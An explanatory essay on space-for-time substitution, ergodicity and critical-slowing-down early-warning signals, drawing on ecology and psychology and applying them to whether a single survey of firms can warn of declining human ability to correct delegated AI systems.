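# Space-for-time substitution and ergodicity in cross-sectional early warnings

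## Reading one unit's future from many units today

Space-for-time substitution uses differences among units observed now to infer how one unit changes over time. Ecologists use it when a process is too slow to observe directly. To study how an abandoned field becomes a forest, for example, they visit fields that farmers left 5, 20 and 80 years ago and treat them as successive stages of a single field. The inference is safest when the process is ergodic, which means, roughly, that averages over time in one unit equal averages across units at one time. Much of the dispute over the method is about how far researchers can rely on it when the process is not ergodic.

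The same problem faces an analyst who fears that institutions are losing the ability to correct their AI systems. This year the analyst can survey hundreds of firms that differ in how much they delegate to AI, meaning how far they hand tasks and decisions to AI systems that carry them out with little human input. Some firms delegate almost nothing, and others delegate most of their purchasing, pricing and hiring. But no firm has a long record, because the practice is too new. The survey would be much more useful if the heavy delegators showed what the light ones will look like in ten years.

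The wish for such a warning comes largely from the idea of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and states in small steps, without a sudden takeover, as competition pushes institutions to replace people with machines. They argue that this loss could become effectively irreversible. They call for measures such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, early-warning indicators of feedback loops, and research into the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that people might cede authority before they notice the decline, and suggests methods akin to time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies, which need the records that the analyst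 lacks.

### Slow recovery as a warning

An early-warning signal is a statistic that researchers expect to change before a system shifts abruptly to another state. Most such signals rest on critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it nears certain kinds of tipping point. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, picture a ball in a well. In a steep well, the ball rolls back quickly after a push. As the system approaches the tipping point, the well gets shallower, so the ball takes longer to return and wanders further from the bottom.

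The simplest model of this has one line:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

Here x is the distance from the normal state, and a, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of that distance left after one time step. For the analyst, x might be the gap between what a firm's AI system does and what the firm's managers want, measured every quarter. The noise is whatever opens new gaps, such as a bad software update. If a = 0.5, the firm closes half of any gap each quarter, and a gap of 10 shrinks to 1.25 in three quarters. If a = 0.9, the same gap shrinks only to 7.29. As a approaches 1, the share of the gap that the firm closes each quarter approaches zero.

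Two statistics of the series reveal a, and Le Penru, Bury and colleagues (2025), in *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points*, derive both in a few lines. Suppose that the noise has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent of x. Squaring both sides of the model and averaging gives

variance of x = a² · (variance of x) + σ²

and therefore a variance of σ²/(1−a²). Multiplying both sides by x(t) and averaging instead gives the lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between each value and the next, which is simply a. With σ² = 1, the variance is 1.33 at a = 0.5, 1.96 at a = 0.7 and 5.26 at a = 0.9, so most of the rise comes late. The first derivation also puts the same variance on both sides of the equation, at time t and at time t+1. It assumes, in other words, that the system is not changing while someone measures it.

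Variance alone can mislead. A firm with *a* fixed at 0.5 also reaches a variance of 5.26 if σ² rises from 1 to about 3.95, meaning that outside shocks get larger. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) treats this as a serious source of false alarms. Autocorrelation in this model does not depend on σ², so it is worth checking both.

There are also transitions that critical slowing down does not announce. Dakos, Boulton and their co-authors distinguish a gradual drift towards a threshold, which the signals suit, from a random shock that throws the system out of its well, which mostly comes unannounced. A further possibility is that conditions change faster than the system can follow. On this case the two reviews disagree: Dakos and colleagues think that it could show early warning, while Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes expect no slowing down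 before it. The disagreement matters for AI, since firms may adopt it quickly. Smooth transitions can produce the same signals too, so a rising a is evidence of slower recovery and only weak evidence of a cliff ahead. (An analyst worried about correction would probably want to know about slower recovery anyway. Whether delegation to AI has a tipping point at all is an open question, and Kulveit and colleagues list it as one.)

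### How long a record the statistics need

Estimating a takes many observations. With n of them, the standard error is roughly the square root of (1−a²)/n. A firm with three years of quarterly figures has n = 12, and if its true a is 0.5, the standard error is 0.25. A band of two standard errors either side runs from 0, where the firm corrects everything within a quarter, to 1, where it corrects nothing. Getting the standard error down to 0.1 takes 75 quarters, almost 19 years. That gives only the level of a, but the warning is a rise in a, so the analyst has to compare at least two stretches of the record.

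Analysts usually slide a window along the series, compute the statistic at each position and look for a trend. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes give 30 to 50 observations per window as a minimum for variance or autocorrelation, and mention half the length of the series as a common initial window length. Following both guidelines requires 60 to 100 observations, or 15 to 25 years of quarterly data.

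If a gap takes months to close, measuring daily adds little information, because readings a day apart are nearly identical. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) gives approximate formulas in which the error of the variance estimate depends on the length of the window in years, not on the number of readings within it. The paper studies the system of Atlantic currents that carries warm water north. Continuous monitoring of this system began only in 2004, so the paper uses monthly sea-surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 as a proxy. In the fitted model, a 50-year window can detect the increase in variance at 95% confidence only after the system has covered more than half of the distance to its threshold. At that point, detecting the increase in autocorrelation takes a window of about 75 years. These figures are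 specific to a slow ocean current and can't be used to estimate how fast firms change, but in any system the window must be long compared with the recovery time and short compared with the time the system takes to drift towards its threshold.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, tested how often the signals work on records of realistic length. They used three data sets: a simulated population with 40 points, a laboratory population of water fleas with 16, and an ice-core record of a past glaciation with 121. They fitted two models to each data set, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a threshold. They then generated 500 artificial series from each fitted model and checked how well various indicators told the two groups apart. The table gives the share of approaching collapses that each method detected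 when they allowed false alarms in 5% of the stable series.

| Data set | Points | Caught by rising variance | Caught by comparing the fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

Rising variance catches no more than 5% of collapses at a 5% false-alarm rate, even on the longest of the three records. This is no better than chance, so a long record is not enough. Length did help the better method, but the test was favourable because the artificial collapses were exactly the kind that the indicators presuppose. *Science at Risk* (2025) also reports that early-warning signals lose predictive power as the series gets shorter. Its main example is the collapse of whale populations in the twentieth century, where body sizes and catch records contained signals up to 40 years ahead, but finding those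 signals depended on someone having kept the records.

Boettiger and Hastings also point out that, strictly, rising variance should be measured across an ensemble of many copies of the same system, all equally far from the threshold. Researchers have only one copy of a given lake, so they average over a window of time instead. This treats the series as ergodic within the window, even though the purpose is to find out whether the system is changing. Time-series warnings therefore already involve a substitution, since they use observations over time in place of observations across copies. A survey of several hundred firms looks at first like the missing ensemble.

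### What a snapshot is meant to supply

A snapshot is data on many units at one date, such as a survey of 400 firms in December 2026. A trajectory is one unit's path through time, such as a firm's quarterly figures from 2026 to 2036. The analyst wants to infer a trajectory from a snapshot. Each unit's stage, meaning how far it has gone in the process, is supposed to connect the two. For a firm, the stage is the share of its decisions that it delegates to AI. When the units are sites and the stage is age, ecologists call the set a chronosequence and read its sites as the stages of one site's development, as with the row of abandoned fields.

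Suppose that 100 firms at an early stage all have a = 0.5 and 100 firms at a late stage all have a = 0.9, with σ² = 1 and the same normal state for every firm. The variance of the gap would be about 1.33 across the early firms, give or take 0.2, and about 5.26 across the late firms, give or take 0.75. A single survey would show this difference, which would take decades to appear in one firm's own record.

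Ecologists already reason in this way. Le Penru and colleagues name space-for-time substitution, through monitoring along gradients of human or climatic pressure, as one remedy for short records. Kéfi, Guttal and colleagues (2014), in *Early Warning Signals of Ecological Transitions*, present statistics for maps of vegetation and similar data, and apply them to simulated landscapes under increasing stress. They treat the two kinds of data as interchangeable, describing their analysis as mimicking several snapshots of an ecosystem taken over time or at different locations along a gradient of degradation. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, suggest that the indicators could also rank patients, coral reefs or markets by how close each is to a threshold, much as the analyst wants to do with firms.

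The numerical example worked because all firms at the same stage were identical. Real units may differ for reasons unrelated to stage. In *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, Masuda (2026) describes using a single snapshot as replacing the time axis with the spatial one, and notes that the elements of an irregular network can settle at different levels even far from any tipping point. A bank and a haulage company might likewise differ before either has bought any AI.

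### Stationary, homogeneous, ergodic

Three terms describe when such differences do no harm. A process is stationary if its statistical properties, such as mean and variance, do not change over time. For example, a firm's gap would be stationary if it had the same average and spread in 2030 as in 2026. In *Ergodicity in psychology*, Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) describe a process that is not stationary. A student learning calculus is likely to be more frustrated in the first weeks than later, so the date of measurement matters.

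Units are homogeneous if they all follow the same process with the same parameters, as 400 firms would if each had a = 0.5 and the same normal state. Hamaker and Schuurman show how this condition can fail with an invented diary study in which everyone becomes less anxious by the same amount after a drink. In a survey on a single evening, however, the people who drank more are more anxious, the reverse of the effect within each person, because people differ in how much they usually drink and how anxious they usually are.

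A process is ergodic if averages over time in one unit equal averages across units at one time. If a stays at 0.5 for all 400 firms, the variance across firms on one day and the variance over one firm's very long record are both 1.33. Hamaker and Schuurman require both stationarity and homogeneity for ergodicity, following the psychologist Peter Molenaar, who brought the concept into their field from thermodynamics.

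A firm whose *a* climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 is not stationary, and a population with some firms at 0.5 and others at 0.9 is not homogeneous on the day of the survey. Strict ergodicity therefore fails whenever there is anything to warn about. A weaker condition could still hold, in which all firms follow the same path but start at different dates.

### Three positions

Researchers disagree about how useful that weaker possibility is. Some argue that substitution works well enough to use where no long record exists. On this view, the units share a path, their stage along it explains most of the difference between them, and the remaining differences are noise that a large sample averages out. Researchers who treat places along a gradient as equivalent to dates in a series rely on similar assumptions, whether or not they defend them.

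The opposing view is that the inference is valid only for ergodic processes. Hamaker and Schuurman come close to this view. They write that without ergodicity, results from a population do not carry over to the individual, and that researchers should either test for ergodicity or follow individuals over time. If they are right, the analyst has to wait and observe the unit itself.

An intermediate position holds that conditions weaker than ergodicity are enough, provided that someone checks them. For instance, units might differ in their usual levels, so long as the analyst knows those levels. Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, found in simulations that raw snapshots mix fixed differences between units with real change, and that subtracting each unit's own baseline made the variance a much more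 dependable signal. But a baseline is an earlier measurement of the same unit, taken far from the tipping point, so an analyst with only one survey does not have it.

The positions differ on questions of fact as well as principle. One question is whether units at different stages follow one path, or whether the firms that delegated early differed from the start. Another is whether the between-unit relation (how two variables go together across different units) matches the within-unit relation (how they go together over time in one unit). A third is whether a variance or an autocorrelation still measures slow recovery when the numbers come from many units instead of one. Every check on substitution seems to need at least some units measured more than once. If the checks took as long as the record that substitution is meant to replace, the conditional position would in practice lead the analyst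 to the same choice as the strict one.

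## The case for substitution: sites of different ages as one sequence

An abandoned field that is turning into a forest is not stationary, and the defenders of substitution do not need it to be. They rely on the weaker condition that all sites follow the same path from different starting dates. Write s for a site's age, f(s) for the state that the shared path implies at that age, and u for whatever is peculiar to the site, such as a damp hollow or a nearby source of seeds. An ecologist who visits the site measures

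y = f(s) + u

If u averages zero at every age, the average of y over many sites of age s is f(s). The averages at 5, 20 and 80 years are then three points on the path of a typical field. Most of the work in a chronosequence study goes into making that assumption about u believable.

### From a set of sites to a sequence

Ecologists first date the sites. For old fields, they compare aerial photographs from different years to find when farming stopped. *Impacts of Land-Use Changes on Vegetation and Ecosystem Functioning* (2021) warns that the early photographs may be missing or hard to date, and that farmers sometimes abandon a field for a few years, then cultivate it again. On older ground, ecologists count tree rings, measure lichens or identify pollen in sediment. Potassium-argon dating can give the age of lava.

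Walker, Wardle and colleagues (2010), in *The use of chronosequences in studies of ecological succession and soil development*, require matched sites, all formed from the same parent material (the rock or sediment that the soil develops from). Climate, slope and earlier land use should be alike too, because any of them could produce a difference that looks like an effect of age. Walker and colleagues also recommend placing several plots at random within each age to measure how much sites of the same age differ.

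The ecologist then orders the sites by age and reads them as one sequence. When studying species, the ecologist notes which plants dominate at each age. When studying a quantity, the ecologist usually regresses it on age. *Practical Guide to Measuring Wetland Carbon Pools and Fluxes* (2023) describes how researchers relate the carbon in restored wetlands to the years since restoration. If wetlands restored 5, 15 and 30 years ago held 20, 30 and 45 tonnes of carbon per hectare, the slope would be 1 tonne per hectare per year, although nobody had measured any wetland twice.

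Some researchers also check whether the distance between sites could explain the pattern. *Divergent community assembly processes and multifunctionality contributions* (2025) compared plots in China's Tengger Desert that had similar treatment and starting conditions, the oldest of them 53 years into restoration. Differences in soil bacteria between plots correlated with the gap in age but not with distance, so the pattern is unlikely to have arisen only because neighbouring plots resemble each other. The oldest plots could still have been different from the beginning.

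### The same logic in a life table

Johnson and Miyanishi (2008) point out in *Testing the assumptions of chronosequences in succession* that a chronosequence makes the same assumption as a static life table, which demographers use to estimate survival from the ages of people alive today. Suppose that a census counts 1,000 newborns and 800 people aged 60. A static life table based on these counts would put survival to age 60 at 80%. This figure is right if 1,000 people were also born 60 years ago and nobody has moved in or out. If only 900 were born then, the true survival rate is 89%. Even a correct figure for the past is a poor forecast for today's newborns if medicine keeps improving.

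The number of births corresponds to a site's starting conditions, and the death rates correspond to everything that happens to the site afterward. Johnson and Miyanishi state the assumption strictly, requiring that sites differ only in age and that every site has had the same history, in both its living and its non-living parts.

Critics of space-for-time substitution compare it to life expectancy, but the comparison also helps the method's defenders. A country's published life expectancy usually combines one year's death rates at every age, so it describes a life that no actual person will live, yet people still find it useful. Demographers, however, can use birth registers and old censuses to work out how far off the figure is, while an ecologist with a row of fields often has nothing comparable.

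### When the conditions hold

Walker and colleagues wrote partly in answer to Johnson and Miyanishi. They accept that ecologists have often misused chronosequences, and they try to specify when the method is safe. Above all, they want independent evidence that the sites are linked in time. This could include tree stumps from an earlier stage, old photographs, overlapping tree-ring patterns or decades-old plot measurements.

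Their other conditions concern the process itself:

- Paths should converge, so that sites become more alike as they age and u shrinks.
- Diversity should be low, since fewer species can arrive in fewer different orders.
- Turnover should be rapid. A dense thicket of ferns can hold a site at one stage for a long time, and its age then reveals little about its stage.
- Disturbance should be rare and mild, because a flood or an invasive species can push a site onto another path.

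Walker and colleagues rate how useful the method is under combinations of these conditions, with separate ratings for plant succession (the change in plant species and structure after a disturbance) and soil development.

| Conditions | Plant succession | Soil development |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, converging paths | Very useful | Very useful |
| Predictable, diverging paths | Useful | Useful |
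| Unpredictable, converging paths | Useful | Useful |
| Unpredictable, diverging paths | Not useful | Not useful |
| Few species, little disturbance | Useful | Useful |
| Few species, much disturbance | Useful during build-up, not during long-term decline | Useful |
| Many species, little disturbance | Not useful | Useful |
| Many species, much disturbance | Potentially misleading | Not useful |

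These ratings are expert judgements, not measured error rates. An ecologist also has to know whether the paths converge before using the table, and a single survey may not be enough to determine that.

Whether sites of different ages can be treated as one sequence depends on the property being studied as well as the place. Walker and colleagues consider soil development, plant cover, vegetation structure and species richness (the number of species) well suited to the method because they tend to change fairly steadily and predictably. Species composition and abundance are poorly suited. On pastures in Puerto Rico, for example, richness and total plant cover converged over time, but the particular species and their numbers showed no such trend, which makes sense because many different sets of species can cover the same ground. Similarly, the share of AI decisions that a person reviews might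 follow a common course across firms even if the choice of tools and the order in which departments adopt them do not.

### A test on 21,000 years of pollen

Walker and colleagues argue mostly from cases. Blois, Williams and colleagues (2013) tested substitution directly in *Space can substitute for time in predicting climate-change effects on biodiversity*. Lake sediments trap pollen in layers, which record the plants that grew nearby. The cores came from across eastern North America and covered about 21,000 years, so the team had many units and a long record of each, a combination the analyst of AI delegation lacks.

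They built two data sets from the pollen records, one comparing places and the other comparing dates. Both recorded differences in plants and in climate. The team then modelled how plant communities change with climate, and compared predictions of change over time based on the spatial data with those based on the temporal data. If climate had affected plants in the same way across space and through time, the two sets of predictions should have been equally accurate.

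Predictions from space were about 72% as accurate as predictions from time. This is a ratio between two sets of predictions, so it does not mean that the spatial ones were right 72% of the time. On a scale where the temporal predictions scored 50, the spatial ones would score 36. (Sakai (2013), in *Understanding the past and predicting the future by looking across space and time*, a university news release, gives 72% as the share of variation in the time data that the spatial model explained, which is a different quantity.)

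That is a fairly good result for someone with no time series. But the spatial predictions did poorly in the Holocene, roughly the last 11,700 years, when the climate varied much less over time than from place to place. Blois and colleagues also had to subsample their data so that the range of climates across sites matched the range over time. An analyst with only one survey would have to guess the range over time, because it depends on how much conditions will change.

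The test also differs from a row of abandoned fields because its sites vary along a gradient of climate, not age. Fukami and Wardle (2005), in *Long-term ecological dynamics*, use "direct substitution" for comparisons of sites of different ages and "indirect substitution" for comparisons of sites that differ in another condition, such as temperature. Indirect substitution also assumes that, as the condition changes over time, a site will change in the same way that sites now differ along the gradient. A survey of firms is closer to indirect substitution, because a firm's share of delegated decisions is not an age. Sakai suggests that the pollen result should give others who use similar models, potentially including economists, more confidence. In the same release, Williams, a co-author of the study, says more cautiously that the assumption works well "at these spatial and temporal scales".

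### Why long horizons help

Over a long span, the change the process causes keeps growing, while a fixed difference between sites stays the same size. Suppose a soil gains 1 tonne of carbon per hectare each year, and the older sites in a survey started with 20 tonnes more than the younger ones. If the two groups are 5 years apart, the survey shows a difference of 25 tonnes when the true change is 5, and a larger sample would not remove this error. If they are 200 years apart, it shows 220 when the true change is 200, an error of only 10%.

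The effects of random events such as storms accumulate, but if they add up like a random walk, their typical total grows only with the square root of time. Over a span 100 times as long, a steady trend produces 100 times as much change, while the noise is only 10 times as large.

A long span also gives slow responses time to finish. *Divergent Spatial and Temporal Sensitivities of Forest Biomass to Climate* (2026) reports that the relation between climate and forest biomass was about ten times steeper across places than over time. It says this is probably because differences between places reflect long-term adjustment of species and soils, while short records end before forests have adjusted.

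If that is right, a span is long enough when it is long compared with the response, and a few years may be enough for some organisms. Banet and Trexler (2013), in *Space-for-Time Substitution Works in Everglades Ecological Forecasting Models*, used monitoring data from Florida to predict how populations of a small fish, the bluefin killifish, respond when the marsh dries out. Their spatial models did about as well as the temporal ones, and sometimes better, provided they stayed within the range of the original data. After comparing this result with other studies, they suggest that substitution works best where sites are well connected and have similar species, and where organisms respond with little lag. *Phenological responses to temperature are similar across spatial and temporal gradients* (2026) also supports substitution, using European records of seasonal timing in plants, which can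 respond to temperature within a single year.

Longer spans give histories more time to diverge. The Hawaiian Islands are probably the best-known long chronosequence. The volcanic surfaces compared there range from about 300 years old to about 4.1 million, and a single tree species dominates the forests throughout. Even so, Walker and colleagues concede that past changes in climate, and phosphorus in dust from Asia, make conclusions about particular ages less precise. A long span helps only if the trend becomes larger than the effects of such disturbances. Firms differ by only a few years in when they adopted AI, so any head start the early adopters had could matter as much as the 20 tonnes did between sites 5 years apart.

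### When the alternative is no evidence

*The plural of anecdote is not data* (Bond-Lamberty, Wang and Gower, 2009) begins with the saying "Forests appear stable because the ecologists who study them die." A generation of trees lasts decades to centuries (Viblanc and Muller-Landau, 2025, *Insights Into Ecology, Evolution and Global Change Responses From Very Long-Term Studies*), but according to Walker and colleagues, few direct studies of succession extend beyond several decades.

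Soils can take far longer to change. On the Cooloola dunes in eastern Australia, soil nutrients and forest biomass built up for about 250,000 years and then declined for about 350,000, as water washed nutrients deep into the sand. Long sequences of this kind contradicted the older belief that plant communities end in a stable, self-replacing state. No permanent plot could have run long enough to do so. Fukami and Wardle describe a shorter sequence on lake islands in Sweden, where the last fire was anywhere from a few decades to over 6,000 years ago. Without fire, the islands accumulated a great deal of carbon, but the effects became evident only after several hundred years, so a twenty-year experiment would probably have missed them.

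Fukami and Wardle also cite six long soil sequences, from the tropics to the boreal zone, that showed consistent dynamics. Johnson and Miyanishi are not persuaded by this kind of agreement. They quote a journal editor's remark that these chronosequences cannot all be wrong, and reply that repeating a faulty method does not strengthen its conclusions. Agreement across six regions does make an accident of local history an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a change in global climate, which would have affected all six.

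Finally, Walker and colleagues argue that space-for-time substitution gives insights "that cannot be achieved in any other way", and that dismissing it wholesale would impede the field. They add that even a mistaken sequence can serve as a null model, a definite claim for later work to refute. For instance, ecologists who assumed a single line of succession on sand dunes later discovered a network of paths.

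Critics reply that a wrong sequence can be worse than none. At Glacier Bay in Alaska, ecologists inferred from sites of different ages that alder, which adds nitrogen to the soil, prepares the ground for spruce. They extended the idea to other places before later studies of the same area contradicted it. A forester who believed it might plant alder to help spruce seedlings, but alder generally hinders them. Walker and colleagues themselves say that chronosequences brought "more confusion than clarity" in this case. Johnson and Miyanishi add that much management advice rests on chronosequences, and that most of the 249 papers they found from 2000 to 2007 did not test the method's assumptions.

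If the person deciding knows how weak the evidence is, they can give it little weight, so in principle it can't make the decision worse. But no one can tell how weak it is from the row of sites alone. The argument from necessity is also different for AI, because a soil scientist cannot wait 250,000 years, whereas the analyst can survey the same firms again in two years. The reason to act on a single survey would be that the loss of human influence might be irreversible by then, but that urgency does not make the survey more accurate.

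## The case against: why only ergodic processes allow the inference

Strict critics of substitution start from the fact that the averages in a chronosequence describe a typical field, and no actual field has to behave like it. Their argument rests on George Birkhoff's 1931 theorem, which gives conditions under which averaging across many units must produce the same answer as following one unit for a very long time.

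### Birkhoff's theorem

*Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* illustrates the two averages with a spreadsheet of 100 rows for people and 100 columns for days. Each cell might hold the minutes one person exercised on one day. Averaging a column gives an ensemble average across people on a single day, while averaging a row gives a time average over one person's 100 days. If the process is ergodic, the two agree except for sampling error. Likewise, if 20% of an ergodic population smokes today, everyone in it smokes for 20% of their life.

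The theorem concerns a row that goes on forever. Write x(t) for the state of one unit at time t, and g(x) for whatever the researcher wants to average. With g(x) = x the result is a mean, and with g(x) equal to the squared distance from the mean it is a variance. For a process that is stationary and ergodic,

[g(x(1)) + g(x(2)) + … + g(x(T))] / T → E[g(x)] as T → ∞

The left side is the time average in one unit. E[g(x)] is the ensemble average, meaning the average of g at one date over an unlimited collection of copies of the unit, all subject to the same rules of chance. The arrow means that the left side comes as close to the right side as anyone could ask, and stays there, if T is large enough. The result requires only that the average of g is finite, and it holds with probability one. (A fair coin could in principle land heads forever, but the probability of that is zero.)

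Stationarity guarantees that each unit's time average settles on some number, but not that this number is the same for every unit. Suppose everyone in a crowd draws a coin from a bag and tosses it forever. Half of the coins are fair and half have heads on both sides. About 75% of the crowd gets heads on every toss, so the process is stationary, but each person's share of heads settles at either 50% or 100%, depending on their coin. Ergodicity rules this out by requiring that the possible histories not split into separate groups, like those of the two kinds of coin, that a unit can never leave.

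The theorem does not specify how large T has to be. In the one-line model of a firm's gap, with a = 0.9 and a noise variance of 1, the average of 100 quarterly readings from one firm has a standard error of almost 1, because each reading largely repeats the one before. The standard error is only 0.23 for the average of one reading from each of 100 independent firms. So where ergodicity does hold, a snapshot is a much more efficient way to learn about a single unit, which is a good part of its appeal.

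### Molenaar's two conditions

In a 2004 manifesto for the scientific study of individuals, Molenaar used the theorem to argue against standard practice in psychology. *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches* (Molenaar, 2015) restates the argument using a cube of data whose three axes are people, variables and occasions. Researchers can take a slice covering many people on one occasion, or one person on many occasions. Either slice yields a covariance matrix, a table of how much each variable varies and how each pair of variables varies together. Psychologists usually compute the matrix across people, then interpret it as a description of how a person works. Molenaar asks when the two matrices have to match.

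For processes with normally distributed values, the structure across people and the structure within a person have to match if each person's process is stationary and the population is homogeneous. Stationarity here rules out trends and cycles, and requires the dependence between readings to vary only with the time between them. If either condition fails, Molenaar concludes, there is "no lawful relation" between the two structures. Learning, development and adaptation all involve growth or decline, so they are almost never stationary. Molenaar recommends analysing individual records first, and only then looking for what the individuals have in common.

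This conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The theorem guarantees that the two structures agree when its conditions hold, but it does not show that they must disagree otherwise. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* gives the example of height and weight. Taller people tend to be heavier, and a child who grows taller also gets heavier, so the relation is positive both across people and within the child, even though a growing child is not stationary. Borsboom and Haslbeck, in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, describe Molenaar's result more mildly, as showing that findings from one kind of analysis rarely transfer to the other. Even the milder version is a serious problem for anyone with a single survey, because they can't tell from the survey whether the relation they found is an exception.

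### How each condition fails

Exercise can behave like the bag of coins. Suppose half the people in a population average 20 minutes a day and the other half average 60. Each person's daily figure varies around their own average with a standard deviation of 10, and nobody's habits change. The group average is 40 minutes, but each person's long-run average is 20 minutes above or below that.

The spread is misleading too. One person's daily figures have a variance of 100. The variance across people on a single day is 500, because the differences between personal averages add 400. A larger survey would only estimate the 500 more precisely. Repeating the survey next year would give a mean of 40 and a variance of 500 again, so stable results from repeated surveys are not evidence that a process is ergodic.

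People can also differ in how they respond. Hamaker and Schuurman describe schoolchildren for whom effort usually led to better performance, and better performance to a stronger feeling of control. Some of the children then worked harder on the next task, while others relaxed. If the two groups were equally large and the two effects equally strong, pooling all the children would show roughly no relation between control and later effort, even though there was one for every child.

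The other condition fails on its own when everyone is identical but changes over time. A thousand trainees start a language course on the same day. Each trainee's expected test score is 40 at the start and rises by 2 points a week, and luck on the day makes scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 5. A survey in week 2 finds an average of 44. One trainee's time average is about 50 over weeks 0 to 10 and about 60 over weeks 0 to 20, and it never settles because the trainee keeps improving.

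Here the survey gets the variance wrong in the opposite direction. Across trainees in any one week, the variance is 25. Across one trainee's first eleven scores it is about 65, since the improvement counts as variation as well. The exercise survey overstated how much a person varies and this one understates it, so no standard correction could repair both. (With staggered starting dates, a researcher could sort the trainees by week and recover the path, which is why defenders of chronosequences deny that ergodicity is necessary. But the sorting works here only because the example made the trainees identical.)

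### Fast typists and faster typing

The best-known illustration of the problem comes from a 2012 book chapter by Ellen Hamaker, which Kurz (2019) quotes at length in *Individuals are not small groups, II*. People who type faster than others tend to make fewer errors, probably because practice improves both speed and accuracy, but when a person types faster than usual, they make more errors.

Some invented numbers show how large the mistake can be. Let m be a typist's usual speed in words per minute and s the speed today, and let

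errors (%) = 10 − 0.1·m + 0.2·(s − m)

At their usual speeds, someone who types 40 words a minute makes 6% errors and someone who types 60 makes 4%. Speeding up to 60 would raise the slower typist's errors to 10%, but a manager who saw only these figures might recommend it, expecting errors to fall to 4%. Every typist in this example is stationary, and hurrying has the same effect on all of them. The difference in their usual speeds is enough to make the relation between speed and errors across typists opposite in sign to the relation within each typist. Methodologists call the manager's mistake the ecological fallacy. Hoekstra (2025), in *Ecological fallacy*, also calls it the generalization slip.

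A real survey would catch some people on a fast day and others on a slow one, so it would mix the two relations. If B is the variance of usual speeds across people and W is the variance of one person's speed from day to day, the slope in the survey is

(−0.1·B + 0.2·W) / (B + W)

In a varied population with B = 225 and W = 25, the slope is −0.07. Among professionals who all type at similar speeds, B might be only 25, which would make the slope +0.05. Two careful surveys could therefore find slopes of opposite sign even though every typist in both followed the same rule.

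The values −0.1 and 0.2 were also free choices, and neither constrains the other. *What ergodicity means for you* (2024) makes this point more generally, using simulations and analytic results in which processes within a person are independent of differences between people.

Some data support the example. *Typing expertise in a large student population* found error rates of around 12% among the most proficient typists and 20% among the least proficient. These figures only compare different people, and the groups reflect proficiency, not speed alone. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* describes the full reversal for responses in general, where faster people are often more accurate but a person who tries to respond faster becomes less accurate.

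*Ergodic Subspace Analysis* suggests why such cases arise. When two kinds of performance draw on the same resource, such as attention, people with more of it do better at both. Yet a person who spends more attention on speed has less left for accuracy. In firms, good engineers could be the shared resource. A firm with a strong team may both delegate more to AI and correct the AI's errors faster, but delegating more gives any firm's existing team more to correct. A survey would then show that the firms that delegate most correct errors fastest, and the analyst would conclude that delegation is harmless even though it was slowing correction in every firm.

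### How often psychologists check

Speelman, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Most psychological researchers assume their samples are ergodic*, use the term "ergodic fallacy" for assuming ergodicity without checking it. They searched a year of articles in three highly cited journals, covering cognitive, educational and clinical psychology, for statements that made this error. Uher, Arnulf and colleagues (2025), in *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)*, a review that two of the same researchers co-wrote, report that over 88% of the 326 articles drew generic conclusions about "people" or "participants" from an analysis of groups. The share was 93.3% in cognitive psychology, 89.3% in educational psychology and 77.9% in clinical psychology. Speelman and colleagues had predicted that cognitive psychology would have the highest share, because its theories usually concern mechanisms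 that everyone is supposed to have in common.

These figures measure how researchers word their conclusions, not how often the conclusions are wrong. "Participants responded faster after a break" may be loose shorthand for a difference in averages, but it may also be true of nearly all the participants. Uher and colleagues describe a re-analysis that counted how many participants showed each effect in nine famous experiments that other teams had successfully replicated. In seven of the nine, more than 80% did, and in the other two, 70% and 64% did. So the generic wording was roughly right most of the time. But these effects were unusually robust, and a separate re-analysis of existing data sets found that statistically significant results often did not hold for most individuals. According to Hamaker and Schuurman, researchers who tested ergodicity directly, including Fisher and colleagues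 in 2018, found that people differ at least to some extent.

All of these checks needed data on individuals, and usually more than one measurement of each, so an analyst with one survey of firms could not run them. The analyst could still report that the surveyed firms that delegated more were slower to correct errors, without claiming that delegating more slows correction inside a firm.

### A unit that is changing cannot be stationary

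Birkhoff's theorem assumes stationarity, so it does not apply to a firm whose a is rising. At a = 1, the gap becomes a random walk whose variance grows without limit, so its time average has no fixed value to converge to.

Strict critics recommend following individual units instead of surveying many, but this runs into the same difficulty. Boettiger and Hastings object that using moving windows already assumes that the series is ergodic, though they allow an exception for a system that changes slowly enough to look stationary within the window. Hamaker and Schuurman similarly accept that a process can be approximately stationary over a stretch of time, depending on how long the stretch is and how finely the process is measured.

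The error in the approximation depends on the speed of change. If a rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 over 80 quarters, the true variance roughly quadruples. An analyst who splits the record into two windows of 40 quarters gets an average variance of about 1.6 in the first and 3.0 in the second, so the variance appears to less than double. Shorter windows would average over less of the change, but each would contain too few readings to estimate the variance well.

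Boettiger and Hastings add that researchers choose the length and overlap of their windows differently, and that these choices can influence the result. Testing for a trend is also difficult because successive windows share most of their data. The values computed from them are therefore correlated, but the usual rank-correlation test assumes they are independent. With a long enough series, that test will show a significant trend whether or not the data contain a warning.

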